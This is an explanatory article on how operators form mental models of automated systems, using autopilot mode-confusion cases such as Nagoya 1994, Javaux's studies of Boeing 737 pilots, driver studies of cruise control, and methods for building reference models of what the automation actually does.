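# Mental models of complex automated systems: why operators fail to predict them, and how to measure the gap

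## What a mental model of an automated system is

People who work with an automated system predict what it will do next from their picture of how it behaves, which psychologists call a mental model. The study of these models belongs to human factors, the discipline concerned with how people and machines work together. A good deal of the evidence comes from airline cockpits, where pilots supervise computers that do much of the flying and sometimes do something the pilots did not expect.

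In one such case, on 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600 from Taipei was on final approach to Nagoya, Japan, when the first officer, who was flying, engaged go-around mode by mistake. Pilots use this mode to abandon a landing. It applies maximum thrust and makes the aircraft climb. Five seconds later the captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage it, but the mode stayed on. Baxter, Besnard and Riley describe what happened next in *Cognitive Mismatches in the Cockpit*, drawing on the accident report. The first officer tried to push the nose down and throttled back, and the aircraft briefly levelled off. Then the crew engaged the autopilot, which controlled the aircraft's pitch through the adjustable stabiliser at the tail, and the nose came up again. The first officer switched the autopilot off some twenty seconds later, but the nose kept rising, a separate protection against stalling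 cut in, and the aircraft resumed its climb. The captain took over, could not get the nose down either, and twice expressed puzzlement at what the aircraft was doing. It stalled with its nose 52 degrees up and struck the ground tail first, 100 seconds after the first officer's mistake, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

The captain knew which mode was on, but the crew seem not to have understood how it would respond when they pushed against it. Pushing the control column on this aircraft normally disengaged the autopilot, but not below 1,500 feet, and the aircraft was already lower than that. The first officer tried to counter the climb when he could have switched off its cause, and Baxter and colleagues take this as the clearest sign that the crew's mental model no longer matched the aircraft. This is an inference from what the two men did and said, because an accident report cannot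 record what they believed.

### Modes, surprises and opacity

An operator is anyone who supervises or uses an automated system and has to anticipate what it does, such as a pilot, a driver or a user of an AI model. The operator's mental model is an internal representation of the system that the operator uses to predict and explain its behaviour. Norman writes in *Some Observations on Mental Models* that these models are usually inaccurate in technical terms and need only be functional. People keep changing them through use until they get a workable result.

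A mode is a setting of the system that determines what effect an input has. On a digital watch with a few buttons, for example, what a button does depends on the mode the watch is in. A mode transition is a change from one mode to another, which the operator may command or the system may make on its own. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, identify the way airliners change modes as a possible contributor to several incidents and accidents.

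*Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, gives a worked example of a mode transition that no pilot commands. They based an imaginary flight computer on the pilot's guide to a real airliner, the MD-11, and made up much of the rest. In the example, the aircraft picks up speed while descending along a programmed path. If it is over the speed limit when it is 750 feet above the altitude where that limit applies, the computer changes mode and levels the aircraft off. The descent resumes once the speed has dropped to three knots below the limit. A message about the speed limit appears on one screen and later disappears, but the panel that announces the current mode does not change at any point.

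A pilot who encountered this without warning would experience an automation surprise, which occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect. Mode confusion is an automation surprise that happens because the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in or what that mode does. A pilot in the imaginary descent could easily be wrong about the current mode, while Nagoya looks more like a case of misunderstanding what a known mode does.

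A count of reported surprises will understate how often operators are wrong about a system. Baxter and colleagues use "cognitive mismatch" for any difference between the operator's model and how the system is actually working, and they separate the mismatches a crew detects from those it does not. An undetected mismatch surprises nobody until its consequences arrive, so these mismatches can go uncounted. A crew can also have a false alarm, in which they perceive a mismatch although the system is behaving exactly as their model implies.

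A system is opaque when its operator cannot see, or cannot follow, why it acts as it does. Observability is how well the operator can work out the system's present state from what it shows. Predictability is how accurately the operator can say in advance what the system will do. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that their flight computer should announce when it stops and restarts the descent. This would immediately improve observability, but it would improve predictability much less, because a pilot who has never learned the conditions for the change still could not predict it. They concede that the transition itself would remain.

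### Norman's three parts

*Design as Communication* describes a scheme, which Norman first published in 1986, that distinguishes the designer's conception of how a product works (the designer's model) from the mental model the user forms (the user's model). The designer communicates with the user only through the system image, which is everything through which the user meets the system, including displays, controls, labels, manuals and training. Most operators never meet the designers of the system they use, so the designers are not there to correct the system image if it suggests the wrong thing.

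In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman describes a refrigerator he used to own whose system image misled users. It had a freezer compartment and a fresh-food compartment, but only one thermostat and one cooling unit. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so turning either changed both temperatures. The controls were labeled for the two compartments, however, so anyone would conclude that each set the temperature of the compartment it named. The manual advised waiting 24 hours for each adjustment to settle. Even after Norman worked out the correct model, he could not set the temperatures accurately, because nothing in the system image showed which control did which job or where the sensor was.

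Norman says the user should end up with the same model as the designer. That standard is too lenient for an evaluator, because designers can be mistaken too. Rodriguez and colleagues remark that even designers often do not completely understand what their automation can do. The evaluator must instead check operators' models against a reference model, a description of what the system actually does.

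Norman uses *t* for the system, *C(t)* for a conceptual model of it, such as one an engineer or teacher draws up, and *M(t)* for the user's mental model. The investigator never has *M(t)*, only a conception of it, *C(M(t))*, built from experiments and observation. An evaluator who compares a reference model with a reconstruction of what operators believe is therefore comparing *C(t)* with *C(M(t))*, and an apparent gap may come from a mistake in either. In a prediction test, operators state what the system will do in given cases, and the evaluator scores their answers against what it does. This avoids part of the problem because nobody has to reconstruct the operator's model.

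### A false model that predicts well

A functional model is knowledge of what a system does for a given input, while a structural model is knowledge of how it works inside. *Mental models*, a brief set of notes from UC Irvine, describes functional models as good for everyday use. It describes structural models as useful when the system breaks down, but hard to acquire from use alone.

For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents and found two theories of how a household thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. Heating engineers regard this as simplified but essentially right. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, and a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. This is false because the furnace runs at a constant rate. Kempton then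 compared each theory's predictions with what happens in a house.

| Question | Valve theory | Simple feedback theory | In the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does colder weather call for a higher setting? | Yes | No | Often yes: draughts and uneven heating chill the outlying rooms |
| Coming into a cold house, will you feel warm sooner with the dial set high? | Yes | No | Yes: walls and clothing are still cold when the air reaches the normal temperature |
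| Does a lower setting at night save fuel? | Yes | Some holders think reheating cancels the saving | Yes: a cooler house loses less heat |
| Does a steady temperature need frequent adjustment? | Yes | No | No |

The valve theory gets the first three rows right, but for the wrong reasons. Someone who holds the feedback theory also needs to know how houses lose heat to do as well. The valve theory's drawbacks appear in the last row, where people adjust the dial needlessly and waste fuel if they forget to turn it back down.

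Kempton estimated, on thin evidence, that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Of the twelve people in his focused interviews, two held the theory in full and at least three held it in part. He also drew on two small surveys by others and on automatic records from a New Jersey house whose occupants moved the thermostat dial at least hourly while awake. He could not interview the occupants, however, and acknowledged that a household disagreement over the temperature might produce the same pattern. A later British investigation, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, again found distinct and inaccurate models of heating systems, and could classify some accounts of the thermostat under Kempton's feedback theory. The share of people who hold the valve theory is therefore uncertain, but the table does not depend on it.

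A false model is useful only up to a point, however. Norman gives the example of files that appear to be on a user's computer but are stored on a remote machine. This simple model works until the connection drops. Then the user can still see a document but cannot save it, and the model does not explain why. Good predictions in ordinary conditions are therefore weak evidence that an operator will predict well when something has broken.

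### Three steps in using a model

To predict a system's behaviour from a mental model, an operator has to recognise which features of the situation matter, represent how they affect what the system does, and apply that representation to a new case.

Recognition is hard in a cockpit because pilots have too many variables to check. Baxter and colleagues describe how pilots learn which few variables normally indicate the state of the aircraft and watch those. In abnormal conditions, those variables can mislead them. In the imaginary descent, a pilot who did not know the significance of the point 750 feet above the limit altitude would have no reason to check the speed there. The refrigerator owner fails at representation because he has found the right two controls but is wrong about what each one does.

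Someone can know a rule and notice that it applies, yet still fail to work out its result. Norman found that people's ability to "run" their models is severely limited. He watched experienced calculator users write down partial results or press the clear button several times to avoid having to work out what the machine held in memory. An operator under time pressure has less room for such precautions. Asking operators only how a system works can therefore mislead, because a correct explanation shows that they have represented the rule but is little evidence that they would notice when it applied or could work out its result in time. A theory of available, compact and aligned algorithms describes what an algorithm must be like for people to manage such predictions, though it bears mainly on systems trained on data.

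### Why a supervisor has to predict

Baxter and colleagues describe flying as a loop. The pilots choose variables to watch, use the readings to update their idea of the aircraft's current state, compare that state with the one they expected, and make adjustments if the two differ. Without an expected state, pilots cannot make this comparison, so they cannot distinguish a reading that indicates a fault from any other.

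An automatic controller can hide some faults from anyone who watches only the result. Suppose a tank leaks and the controller keeps the level steady by letting in more liquid. The level looks normal until the inlet valve is fully open and can't let liquid in any faster. A supervisor who knew roughly how far open the valve should be would notice the leak much earlier, but knowing that takes a model of the tank and a model of the controller. Rodriguez and colleagues make the general point that the human supervisor of an automated process needs models of both the process and its controller.

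*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist who wrote mainly about process plants, is the classic account of what automation requires of operators. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Usually these are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job because something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, while automation has removed the daily practice that would prepare the operator for it.

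Bainbridge described how operators lose skill and knowledge when they only monitor a process. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only monitored for a long time may have become a beginner again. Their knowledge of the process also fades, because people best retrieve what they use often, and this knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time and decides on minimal information.

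Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Her most serious objection is that if a computer decides faster than a person, on more variables and by more exact criteria, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and where designers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear what that judgement would rest on. Bainbridge calls the task impossible and concludes that, if a human must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate the human can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

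*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies, some of which favour automation. In one that Bainbridge reports, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying. Baxter and colleagues also note that airline accidents had declined since 1992 while passenger numbers rose. The person who must take over still faces the same difficulty, however, and it has outlasted several generations of equipment. A 2017 review of Bainbridge's paper was titled *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the discipline's own remedies, including training, procedures and design, can also enlarge the problem they are meant to solve.

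An evaluator who suspects this kind of problem has to ask whether these operators can predict this system and, if not, whether the cause lies in the operator, the display or the design, because the cause determines what is worth changing. Vakil and Hansman list three approaches for cockpits that match these causes fairly closely. They are to train pilots or change their procedures, to improve the feedback, and to change the process by which engineers design the automation. The operator is the likely cause when other people predict the same equipment well. The display is suspect when the system has the information an operator needs but does not show it, as with the refrigerator. If operators with the right information and sound training still make wrong predictions, the system's behaviour may be too complex to keep in mind or to work out in time. Accidents do not always have just one of these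 causes. At Nagoya the first officer left the mode engaged, which was an operator error, but a clearer display of the mode would have helped little because the captain had already noticed it. The rule that kept the autopilot engaged when the crew pushed on the column below 1,500 feet was part of the design.

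## How operators build their mental models, and what they leave out

Pilots learn how an autopilot behaves from training courses, manuals and flying with it. They learn most from flying, partly because the courses and manuals leave so much out. In a 2014 guide quoted in Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship* (2020), the Flight Safety Foundation reported that many pilots understand autopilot modes poorly. It attributed this partly to training that stresses correct "button pushing" over accurate mental models.

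Manuals also have gaps. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, tried to list every rule by which four vertical modes of the Boeing 737 autopilot turn on and off. He began with the operations manual and found it sometimes incomplete, incoherent or wrong. It scattered the rules for a single mode over several sections, and it never gave the condition under which the aircraft starts to level off at a chosen altitude. To complete the list of 44 rules, he needed a maintenance manual, simulator sessions, and interviews with instructors and an engineer. A pilot who had memorized the operations manual would still have had to learn some of these rules while flying.

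Pilots learn in the air mostly about things that happen often, which Bainbridge noted are also what people recall best. A pilot may level off several times in one flight but may have met an exception to the usual procedure only once, in a classroom.

Pilots can also form false beliefs from flying. In the 737's vertical navigation mode, the flight computer manages the climb or descent. If the pilot has set an intermediate altitude, the aircraft levels off there and the display changes to "ALT HOLD", the label of a different mode, although vertical navigation is still active. The only clue is in the neighbouring column, which shows that the flight computer still controls the thrust. A pilot who trusts the label will conclude that the aircraft is in altitude hold, and since it flies level in either mode, nothing obvious reveals the mistake.

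### Conditions that drop out of the model

Javaux proposed that memory simplifies transition rules in two ways, one of which he called frequential simplification. It depends on how often a pilot encounters a rule and each of its conditions. A rule that rarely operates leaves a weak trace in memory, and the pilot may forget it. Pilots also forget a condition that is nearly always true when they apply a rule, because they almost never see it make a difference.

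To hold the present altitude, for example, a 737 pilot presses a switch. The full rule has two conditions:

(glide-slope mode is off) AND (pilot presses the altitude hold switch) → altitude hold engages

Glide-slope mode follows a radio beam down to the runway, and the altitude hold switch does not work in this mode. Pilots use the switch on every flight but very rarely need it once they are on the beam. If they needed it there on one attempt in 500, a pilot who had forgotten this restriction would still be right about the switch the other 499 times. Javaux describes pilots pressing the switch repeatedly without success when air traffic control tells them to level off on final approach.

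Training can distort these frequencies. Pilots usually practise aborted take-offs in the simulator at high speed, where stopping is most difficult and dangerous. Above 64 knots, pulling the thrust levers back to idle also disconnects the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle stays connected and is still pushing the engines up to take-off thrust, so the levers move forward again if the pilot lets go. Javaux uses this case to show how context complicates a procedure, but it also fits frequential simplification, because a pilot who has practised only at high speed has had no chance to learn that speed matters.

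Some pilots' mental models are missing whole rules. If a pilot commands a climb rate that the aircraft cannot sustain, the aircraft loses speed. Once the speed is more than 5 knots below the selected value and is not recovering, the autopilot abandons the climb rate and changes to a mode that restores the speed. This seldom happens in airline service, and Javaux reports that some pilots do not know the rule exists.

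An operator's mental model can leave out several conditions at once, as the transition out of a go-around shows. Near the target altitude, the autopilot should change from go-around mode to altitude capture, the mode that levels the aircraft off. When the autopilot is flying on two channels, four conditions must be met for this change to happen.

| Condition for altitude capture | How often it holds in a go-around | In the simplified model |
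|---|---|---|
| Go-around mode is on | Always | Kept |
| The target was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when go-around mode engaged | Nearly always, because most airports set a high enough altitude | Forgotten |
| The stabiliser is in a position that suits a single autopilot | Nearly always, because earlier modes seldom move it far | Forgotten |
| The aircraft is close to the target altitude | Whenever the climb nears its end | Kept |

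Suppose a crew abandons an approach at 1,200 feet with a target of 2,000 feet. The gap is only 800 feet, so altitude capture does not engage and the aircraft climbs through 2,000 feet. A pilot who relies on the simplified rule has no reason to check that the mode changed. If the stabiliser is the problem, a steady red light comes on, but it is at the edge of the pilot's view while the pilot is mostly watching one central display.

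Pilots remember the condition that go-around mode is on, even though it is always on in these cases, so how often a condition holds cannot fully explain why they forget it. Presumably they remember this one because they turn the mode on themselves. They forget the conditions that they neither bring about nor normally watch.

### Rules carried too far

Javaux's other mechanism, inferential simplification, comes from the human habit of looking for patterns. He estimated that the complete 737 autopilot has well over a hundred transition rules, and one general rule is easier to remember than several specific ones. The generalisation is often correct. For example, enough force on the control column disengages any of the four modes he analysed, so a pilot can remember one rule instead of four.

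Altitude capture takes over from the level change, vertical speed and take-off modes when the aircraft nears its target altitude. It can also take over from go-around mode, but only if two extra conditions are met. Because go-around mode closely resembles take-off mode, pilots apply the same general rule to it and miss those conditions.

This produces the same wrong rule as forgetting the two conditions through disuse, so we cannot tell from the go-around error which mechanism is responsible. Testing pilots straight after training would help to separate them, because an error already present then could not have come from years of ordinary flying. Javaux concludes that the mechanisms reinforce each other, and the rarity of go-arounds further weakens the correct rule.

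### How the predictions fared

To predict where pilots' knowledge would fail, Javaux wrote the rules as logical expressions and asked instructors at the airline Sabena how often each rule and condition came up. He then worked out which conditions pilots would forget and which general rules they would apply too broadly. He also considered errors caused by having to combine several rules into one plan and by the design of the controls and displays.

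He reported that this approach explained most, if not all, of the difficulties that the instructors and earlier researchers had described. That is only modest support, because he already knew about many of those difficulties when he developed the theory. Stronger support comes from several cases in which he predicted a gap or error that nobody had reported, and the instructors then confirmed it.

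Javaux does not say how many predictions failed. Sabena instructors both supplied the frequencies and confirmed the predictions, so the check was not independent. Some of these instructors rarely flew in normal service. Javaux called the results preliminary and planned to test them with questionnaires and simulator experiments. He also calculated a complexity score for each rule, but it could not predict which kinds of error pilots would make.

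### What drivers learn and forget

Researchers can control what drivers learn about a system before they first use it. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, did this with adaptive cruise control, which controls a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. They selected a matched sample of 51 people from 396 applicants. One group read a realistic description that covered every potential failure, another read an idealistic one that mentioned none, and the third read an incorrect one.

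Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that even wrong and incomplete mental models became more realistic as drivers gained experience. Drivers learned about limitations nobody had told them of, but the more effort they needed to correct their models, the less they trusted and accepted the system. An idealised description raised trust only at first, and unexpected limitations then steadily lowered it. Beggiato concludes that trial and error without accompanying information is not enough to produce stable trust.

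A driver's mental model can leave out limitations that the driver has heard about but not encountered. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues recruited 29 people who had never used a system like Drive Pilot, which drives the car itself under certain conditions. The participants filled in a questionnaire about the system before learning anything about it, after a short instructional video, and after driving with it on a German motorway. Their answers became more accurate at each stage. The answers also became more complete after the video, but they became less complete after the drive, especially about limitations that had not come up on the road.

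Frequential simplification predicts this pattern, but the pattern appeared after a single drive and may only be ordinary forgetting of the video. Every participant drove, so the study cannot separate the effect of driving from the effect of time. The study also found that the video improved drivers' knowledge of some limitations the video did not mention, so generalising from one case to another helped these drivers, although it misled the 737 pilots.

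Such gaps can affect what people do in an emergency. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* that drivers' mental models influenced how they reacted when the cruise control failed, but their trust in it had no effect.

### A simplified rule at Nagoya

At Nagoya, pushing on the control column failed to disengage the autopilot because the aircraft was below 1,500 feet. Frequential simplification would drop the height condition and leave the rule "pushing disengages the autopilot". Pilots rarely have to push against the autopilot so close to the ground, so a crew could fly for years without the height condition mattering. A pilot might also generalise this rule from other modes or aircraft.

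This is a conjecture, and Javaux himself lists Nagoya among accidents in which pilots had trouble predicting what the autopilot would do to the stabiliser. The two explanations are compatible, because a crew who did not know that the autopilot would stay on had no reason to expect it to keep countering their inputs with the stabiliser. Switching the autopilot off did not return the stabiliser to its earlier position.

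### Simplifying on purpose

Pilots also seem to deliberately develop and use simplified models of the autopilot to cope with its complexity. That is the conclusion of *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, which draws on interviews at one US airline and a survey at another. The evidence for particular techniques is mostly individual remarks and examples, so it is unclear how common each one is.

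Some pilots keep to sequences of actions they know will work. One who was about to train on an Airbus said "it's just a matter of having all the buttons pushed the right way". Another saw no need to check the display that announces the mode: "I press the button and the houses get smaller, that's enough for me." An Australian survey of pilots in the Asia-Pacific region found that they sometimes had to enter fictitious data to make the automation do what they wanted.

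Even when a pilot uses only familiar sequences, the autopilot can act without being commanded to. For example, it can abandon a commanded climb rate to protect the aircraft's speed. A pilot who has always kept to familiar sequences may never have seen what causes this.

A pilot can also switch off a puzzling autopilot and start again from a familiar state. On the 737, the correct way to engage altitude hold once the aircraft is on the glide slope is close to a reset. The pilot disconnects the autopilot, turns off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, then reconnects the autopilot and presses the altitude hold switch. This works even if the pilot doesn't understand why the switch had no effect before, so the pilot may never learn the missing condition. Resetting also takes time, and it restores only the autopilot, so the aircraft may still be out of trim, as happened at Nagoya.

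Pilots who change aircraft can learn the new one as the old one plus a list of exceptions. Designers tend to keep most of the older modes in each new autopilot, which makes this easier. When Vakil and Hansman wrote in 2000, their data showed no Airbus A330 or A340 lost in an accident. They attributed this to experience with the earlier A320, which has very similar cockpit automation.

However, the list of exceptions can contain only differences that someone has noticed. Differences in normal flight soon become obvious, but a difference in how the aircraft behaves in an emergency may not appear until one happens. Vakil and Hansman found that accident rates tended to rise shortly after each generation of aircraft entered service, as unforeseen problems emerged, but they warn that accidents are too rare to draw firm conclusions from these rates.

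### Surprises after a year

If experience filled these gaps, pilots would stop reporting surprises as they got to know an aircraft. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) followed Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. He asked pilots how far they agreed with a list of statements, and asked again a year later. The first questionnaire had 166 respondents and the second had 133.

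Vakil and Hansman reproduce pilots' answers to the statement "In the B757 automation, there are still things that happen that surprise me." They report that over half of the pilots were still being surprised after a year on the aircraft. Pilots also said they did not understand some modes and features of the flight computer.

About ten years later, *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* surveyed pilots of the 757 and the closely related 767 at another airline, using many of Wiener's statements. The 562 usable replies came from fewer than 30% of the pilots approached. These pilots had flown the two types for an average of 2,657 hours, yet their pattern of answers was very similar to the one Wiener found.

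The researchers did not take this as proof that the autopilot kept surprising pilots at the same rate. In their interviews, pilots who had never flown an automated aircraft expressed the same concerns as pilots who had. The researchers therefore suggested that pilots draw on a shared set of beliefs about automation when they answer a survey. They used the interviews to predict the shape of the responses to ten statements and were right about nine, including the one about surprises. However, they had already reviewed the survey data, so the predictions were not blind.

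Other evidence also suggests that pilots form beliefs about automation before they have experience with it. *Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999) surveyed Continental Airlines pilots from their first day of 757 training. Most were moving to their first cockpit with computer displays. They were generally positive about automation but worried about losing basic flying skills. Wiener's original finding is therefore good evidence that pilots regarded the aircraft as surprising after a year, but weaker evidence of how often it surprised them.

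Reports of particular events depend less on general attitudes. Vakil and Hansman describe a search of the confidential reports that US flight crews filed between 1990 and 1994, which found 184 relevant to automation problems. Mode transitions and insufficient understanding of the automation were among the most common causes. The vertical flight path or speed, the part of the autopilot that Javaux analysed, was involved in 62.7% of the reports. This share may be inflated, because air traffic control measures altitude more precisely than position, and pilots may report altitude errors more readily as a result. The figures cannot show how often surprises occur, because reporting is voluntary.

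### Informal theories of AI systems

People who use AI models usually have no equivalent of a pilot's training. They form theories from their own use and from what other users tell them, and these theories may be wrong. Javaux's mechanisms suggest where they could fail, but he developed the mechanisms for an autopilot with fixed rules, and their application to AI models is a hypothesis. For example, someone who has only given a chatbot short documents cannot have learned whether length affects its answers. After seeing the chatbot write working code, a user may also assume that its account of how it wrote the code is equally reliable.

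Experience also goes out of date more easily with chatbots than with autopilots. A 737 pilot can rely on a rule learned years ago as long as the autopilot stays the same, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the interface. What the user has learned may then be accurate only for the previous model.

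## Establishing what the system actually does

To judge whether operators predict a system correctly, an evaluator first needs a reference model of what it does. The operating manual can be too incomplete and inaccurate to serve as that model. Javaux could not complete his list of 737 rules from the manual alone. If he had scored pilots against the manual, he would have marked down any who had learned an undocumented rule in flight and passed any who had memorised one of its mistakes.

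Rodriguez and colleagues demonstrate one way to check a manual, using an imaginary flight computer. They wrote out the behaviour a pilot would expect from the pilot's guide and compared it with the computer's specification. The definitions of cruise and early descent were ambiguous, and the expected behaviour and the specification had different conditions for changing from one to the other. The specification also contained control modes that no display shows. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that pilots do not need to know every such mode. An evaluator, however, has to find out which ones can change what the aircraft does. Because the researchers invented much of the computer, their comparison cannot show how often real manuals are wrong.

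Engineering documents have their own gaps. Vakil and Hansman looked for an overall model of the automation in nine airliner types and found no consistent one. The avionics manufacturers they contacted could not supply a functional model or a logic diagram. The documents sent to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) specify the implementation in detail but contain no overall model either.

Software can also behave in ways its designers did not intend. On the MD-80, changing the speed while the autopilot was holding an altitude could switch the autopilot to vertical speed mode, and the aircraft would then drift slowly off that altitude. Vakil and Hansman describe this as an error in the logic. A reference model has to include such errors because pilots will encounter them.

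### Modes and their targets

Programmed automation follows written rules, so an evaluator can list its rules but not those of a system such as a language model. The list starts with the modes. In an autopilot, each basic mode is a control loop that compares a target with a measurement and uses the difference to move a control. In vertical speed mode, for example, if the target is a descent of 1,000 feet a minute and the aircraft is descending at only 800, the autopilot lowers the nose.

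For each mode, the evaluator records what the autopilot controls, what it adjusts to do so, and where the target comes from. Two modes that both make an aircraft descend can differ in these respects. On the MD-11, vertical speed mode holds the chosen rate of descent with the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, and holds the speed with the throttle. To descend in flight level change mode, the autopilot sets the throttle to idle and holds the speed with the elevator, so it doesn't hold a chosen rate of descent. A pilot who confuses these modes may correctly predict a descent but misjudge how steep it will be.

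The model can usually omit the equations inside each loop. Vakil and Hansman think pilots most need to know the type of target and its current value.

One name can cover several modes. An automatic landing runs through altitude hold, glide slope capture, flare and rollout. Each has its own target, so the evaluator should list them separately. The number of modes therefore depends on how someone divides them. When Vakil and Hansman compared aircraft, they could not count the parts of Boeing's and Airbus's most advanced vertical modes because the two manufacturers had divided those modes differently.

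### Transitions between modes

The evaluator then lists the transitions between modes. Vakil and Hansman describe each one by its starting mode, its ending mode, the conditions that must hold and the target in the new mode. The target matters because an aircraft entering vertical speed mode flies level if the target is zero but descends if it is minus 2,000 feet a minute.

They also distinguish armed transitions from those the pilot commands directly and those the autopilot makes on its own. In an armed transition, the pilot makes a selection in advance and the mode changes later, for example when the aircraft reaches the glide slope beam.

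Vakil and Hansman's Hybrid Automation Representation combines the two lists. Control-loop diagrams describe the continuous behaviour within each mode, and a transition diagram connects the modes. For each transition, the diagram lists the conditions, the new target and any light, sound or message that alerts the pilot to the change. Counting the paths through a transition gives a score for its complexity. The table shows part of their diagram for how a Boeing 737 levels off.

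| From | Conditions | To | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | Pilot turns the vertical speed wheel | Vertical speed | The rate on the wheel |
| Vertical speed | Aircraft is about to reach the selected altitude AND the "linger timer" is not running | Altitude capture | The selected altitude |
| Altitude capture | Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | Altitude hold | That altitude |
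| Altitude capture | Pilot changes the selected altitude by more than 100 feet | Vertical speed | The aircraft's vertical speed at that moment |
| Altitude hold | Pilot changes the selected altitude | Vertical speed | Zero |

The conditions have to be exact, because a mistake in one of them can reverse the predicted flight path. In 1994 an Airbus A310 was approaching Orly, near Paris, when the crew lowered the flaps at too high a speed. This made the autopilot switch to a mode that flies towards the selected altitude. Following normal procedure, the crew had already selected the altitude for an abandoned landing. That altitude was above them, so the aircraft pitched up.

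Vakil and Hansman later used this incident as a scenario in an experiment and found that pilots expected the aircraft to keep descending, but more slowly. The pilots understood the trigger correctly and had in mind a set of modes similar to the system's, but they thought that whether the aircraft climbed or descended depended on what it was already doing. It actually depended on whether the selected altitude was above or below the aircraft.

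### The altitude knob on the Boeing 737

The linger timer in the table starts when the pilot changes the selected altitude on a 737. It runs for two seconds, and any further change restarts it. The autopilot cannot begin to capture an altitude while the timer runs. Vakil and Hansman suppose it is meant to keep the aircraft from following every brief change of target as the pilot turns the knob. No display shows whether the timer is running, and they found no mention of the timer in the training material.

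Suppose the aircraft is descending in vertical speed mode at 4,000 feet a minute toward a selected altitude of flight level 290, or about 29,000 feet. As it passes flight level 310, the pilot turns the altitude knob to 350. The aircraft's response depends on how fast the pilot turns the knob.

With a fast turn of the altitude knob, the selected altitude passes the aircraft's own altitude while the timer is still running, so capture cannot begin. By the time the timer runs out, the selected altitude is thousands of feet above the aircraft. The aircraft keeps descending at 4,000 feet a minute and will not level off by itself because it is flying away from its target. If nobody intervened, it would reach sea level in less than eight minutes.

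If the pilot turns the knob very slowly, the timer can run out between clicks. When the selected altitude then comes close to the aircraft's altitude, both conditions for capture are met. The autopilot captures the altitude, changes to altitude hold and levels off near flight level 310, an altitude the pilot did not mean to select.

If the pilot turns the knob at an intermediate rate, or pauses as the selected altitude passes the aircraft's, capture begins and the descent becomes shallower. The next movement of the knob, before the aircraft is level, returns the autopilot to vertical speed mode with the current rate of descent as its new target. If the rate had eased to 2,500 feet a minute, the aircraft would continue descending at that rate.

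Vakil and Hansman ran this scenario in high-fidelity simulators of several aircraft. For the intermediate rate, they turned the knob at about one click per second.

| Aircraft | Fast turn | Intermediate turn | Slow turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-500 | Keeps descending | Begins to level off, then resumes a shallower descent | Levels off near flight level 310 |
| Boeing 757, 767 and 777 | Keeps descending | Levels off a few hundred feet below where capture began | Levels off near flight level 310 |
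| Airbus A320 | Keeps descending | Keeps descending | Keeps descending |

The intermediate result for the 737 does not quite fit the diagram. If every click restarts a two-second timer, clicks one second apart should prevent capture altogether. The clicks may have been less regular than the stated rate suggests, or the timer may not work exactly as described. An evaluator with access to the simulator could settle this by turning the knob at measured intervals. Until then, the three flight paths are better established than the exact timer rule.

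The results also depend on the starting mode. When the 737 was descending in flight level change mode, turning the knob quickly to 350 made the engines spool up at once for a climb. In another mode, the same hand movement produces an unchecked descent.

An evaluator must also record which version of the software a model describes. In flight level change mode, the A320 in the tests switched to vertical speed mode and kept descending when the selected altitude was raised above the aircraft's current altitude. Earlier A320s would have climbed to the new altitude. The manufacturer changed the rule because an accidental turn of the knob could cause a large change in pitch and power.

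### Finding undocumented behaviour

An evaluator cannot test every combination of modes and inputs, so it helps to know where to start. Vakil and Hansman asked pilots in a web survey which transitions they found complex, and the pilots most often named levelling off at an altitude. They then diagrammed that transition from the manuals and tested the doubtful parts in a simulator, varying the aircraft, the starting mode and the speed of the input. If they had turned the knob only at a normal, brisk rate in vertical speed mode, all the aircraft would have behaved the same way and they would have missed the timer.

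Pilots also told them about behaviour that was missing from the manuals, and they confirmed several cases:

- On the Boeing 757 and 767, changing from take-off mode to altitude hold at low altitude can replace the speed the pilot selected with the aircraft's current speed.
- On the same aircraft, switching from flight level change to vertical navigation can change the speed target from a Mach number to an indicated airspeed.
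- On the A320, turning the heading knob while the aircraft is capturing the runway's radio beam returns the autopilot to heading select mode.
- On the 777, the manuals give no reason for a change between two submodes of vertical navigation, one that follows a path and one that holds a speed.

In the first two, the automation is in the mode the pilot expects but has an unexpected target, so an evaluator who recorded only mode names would miss them.

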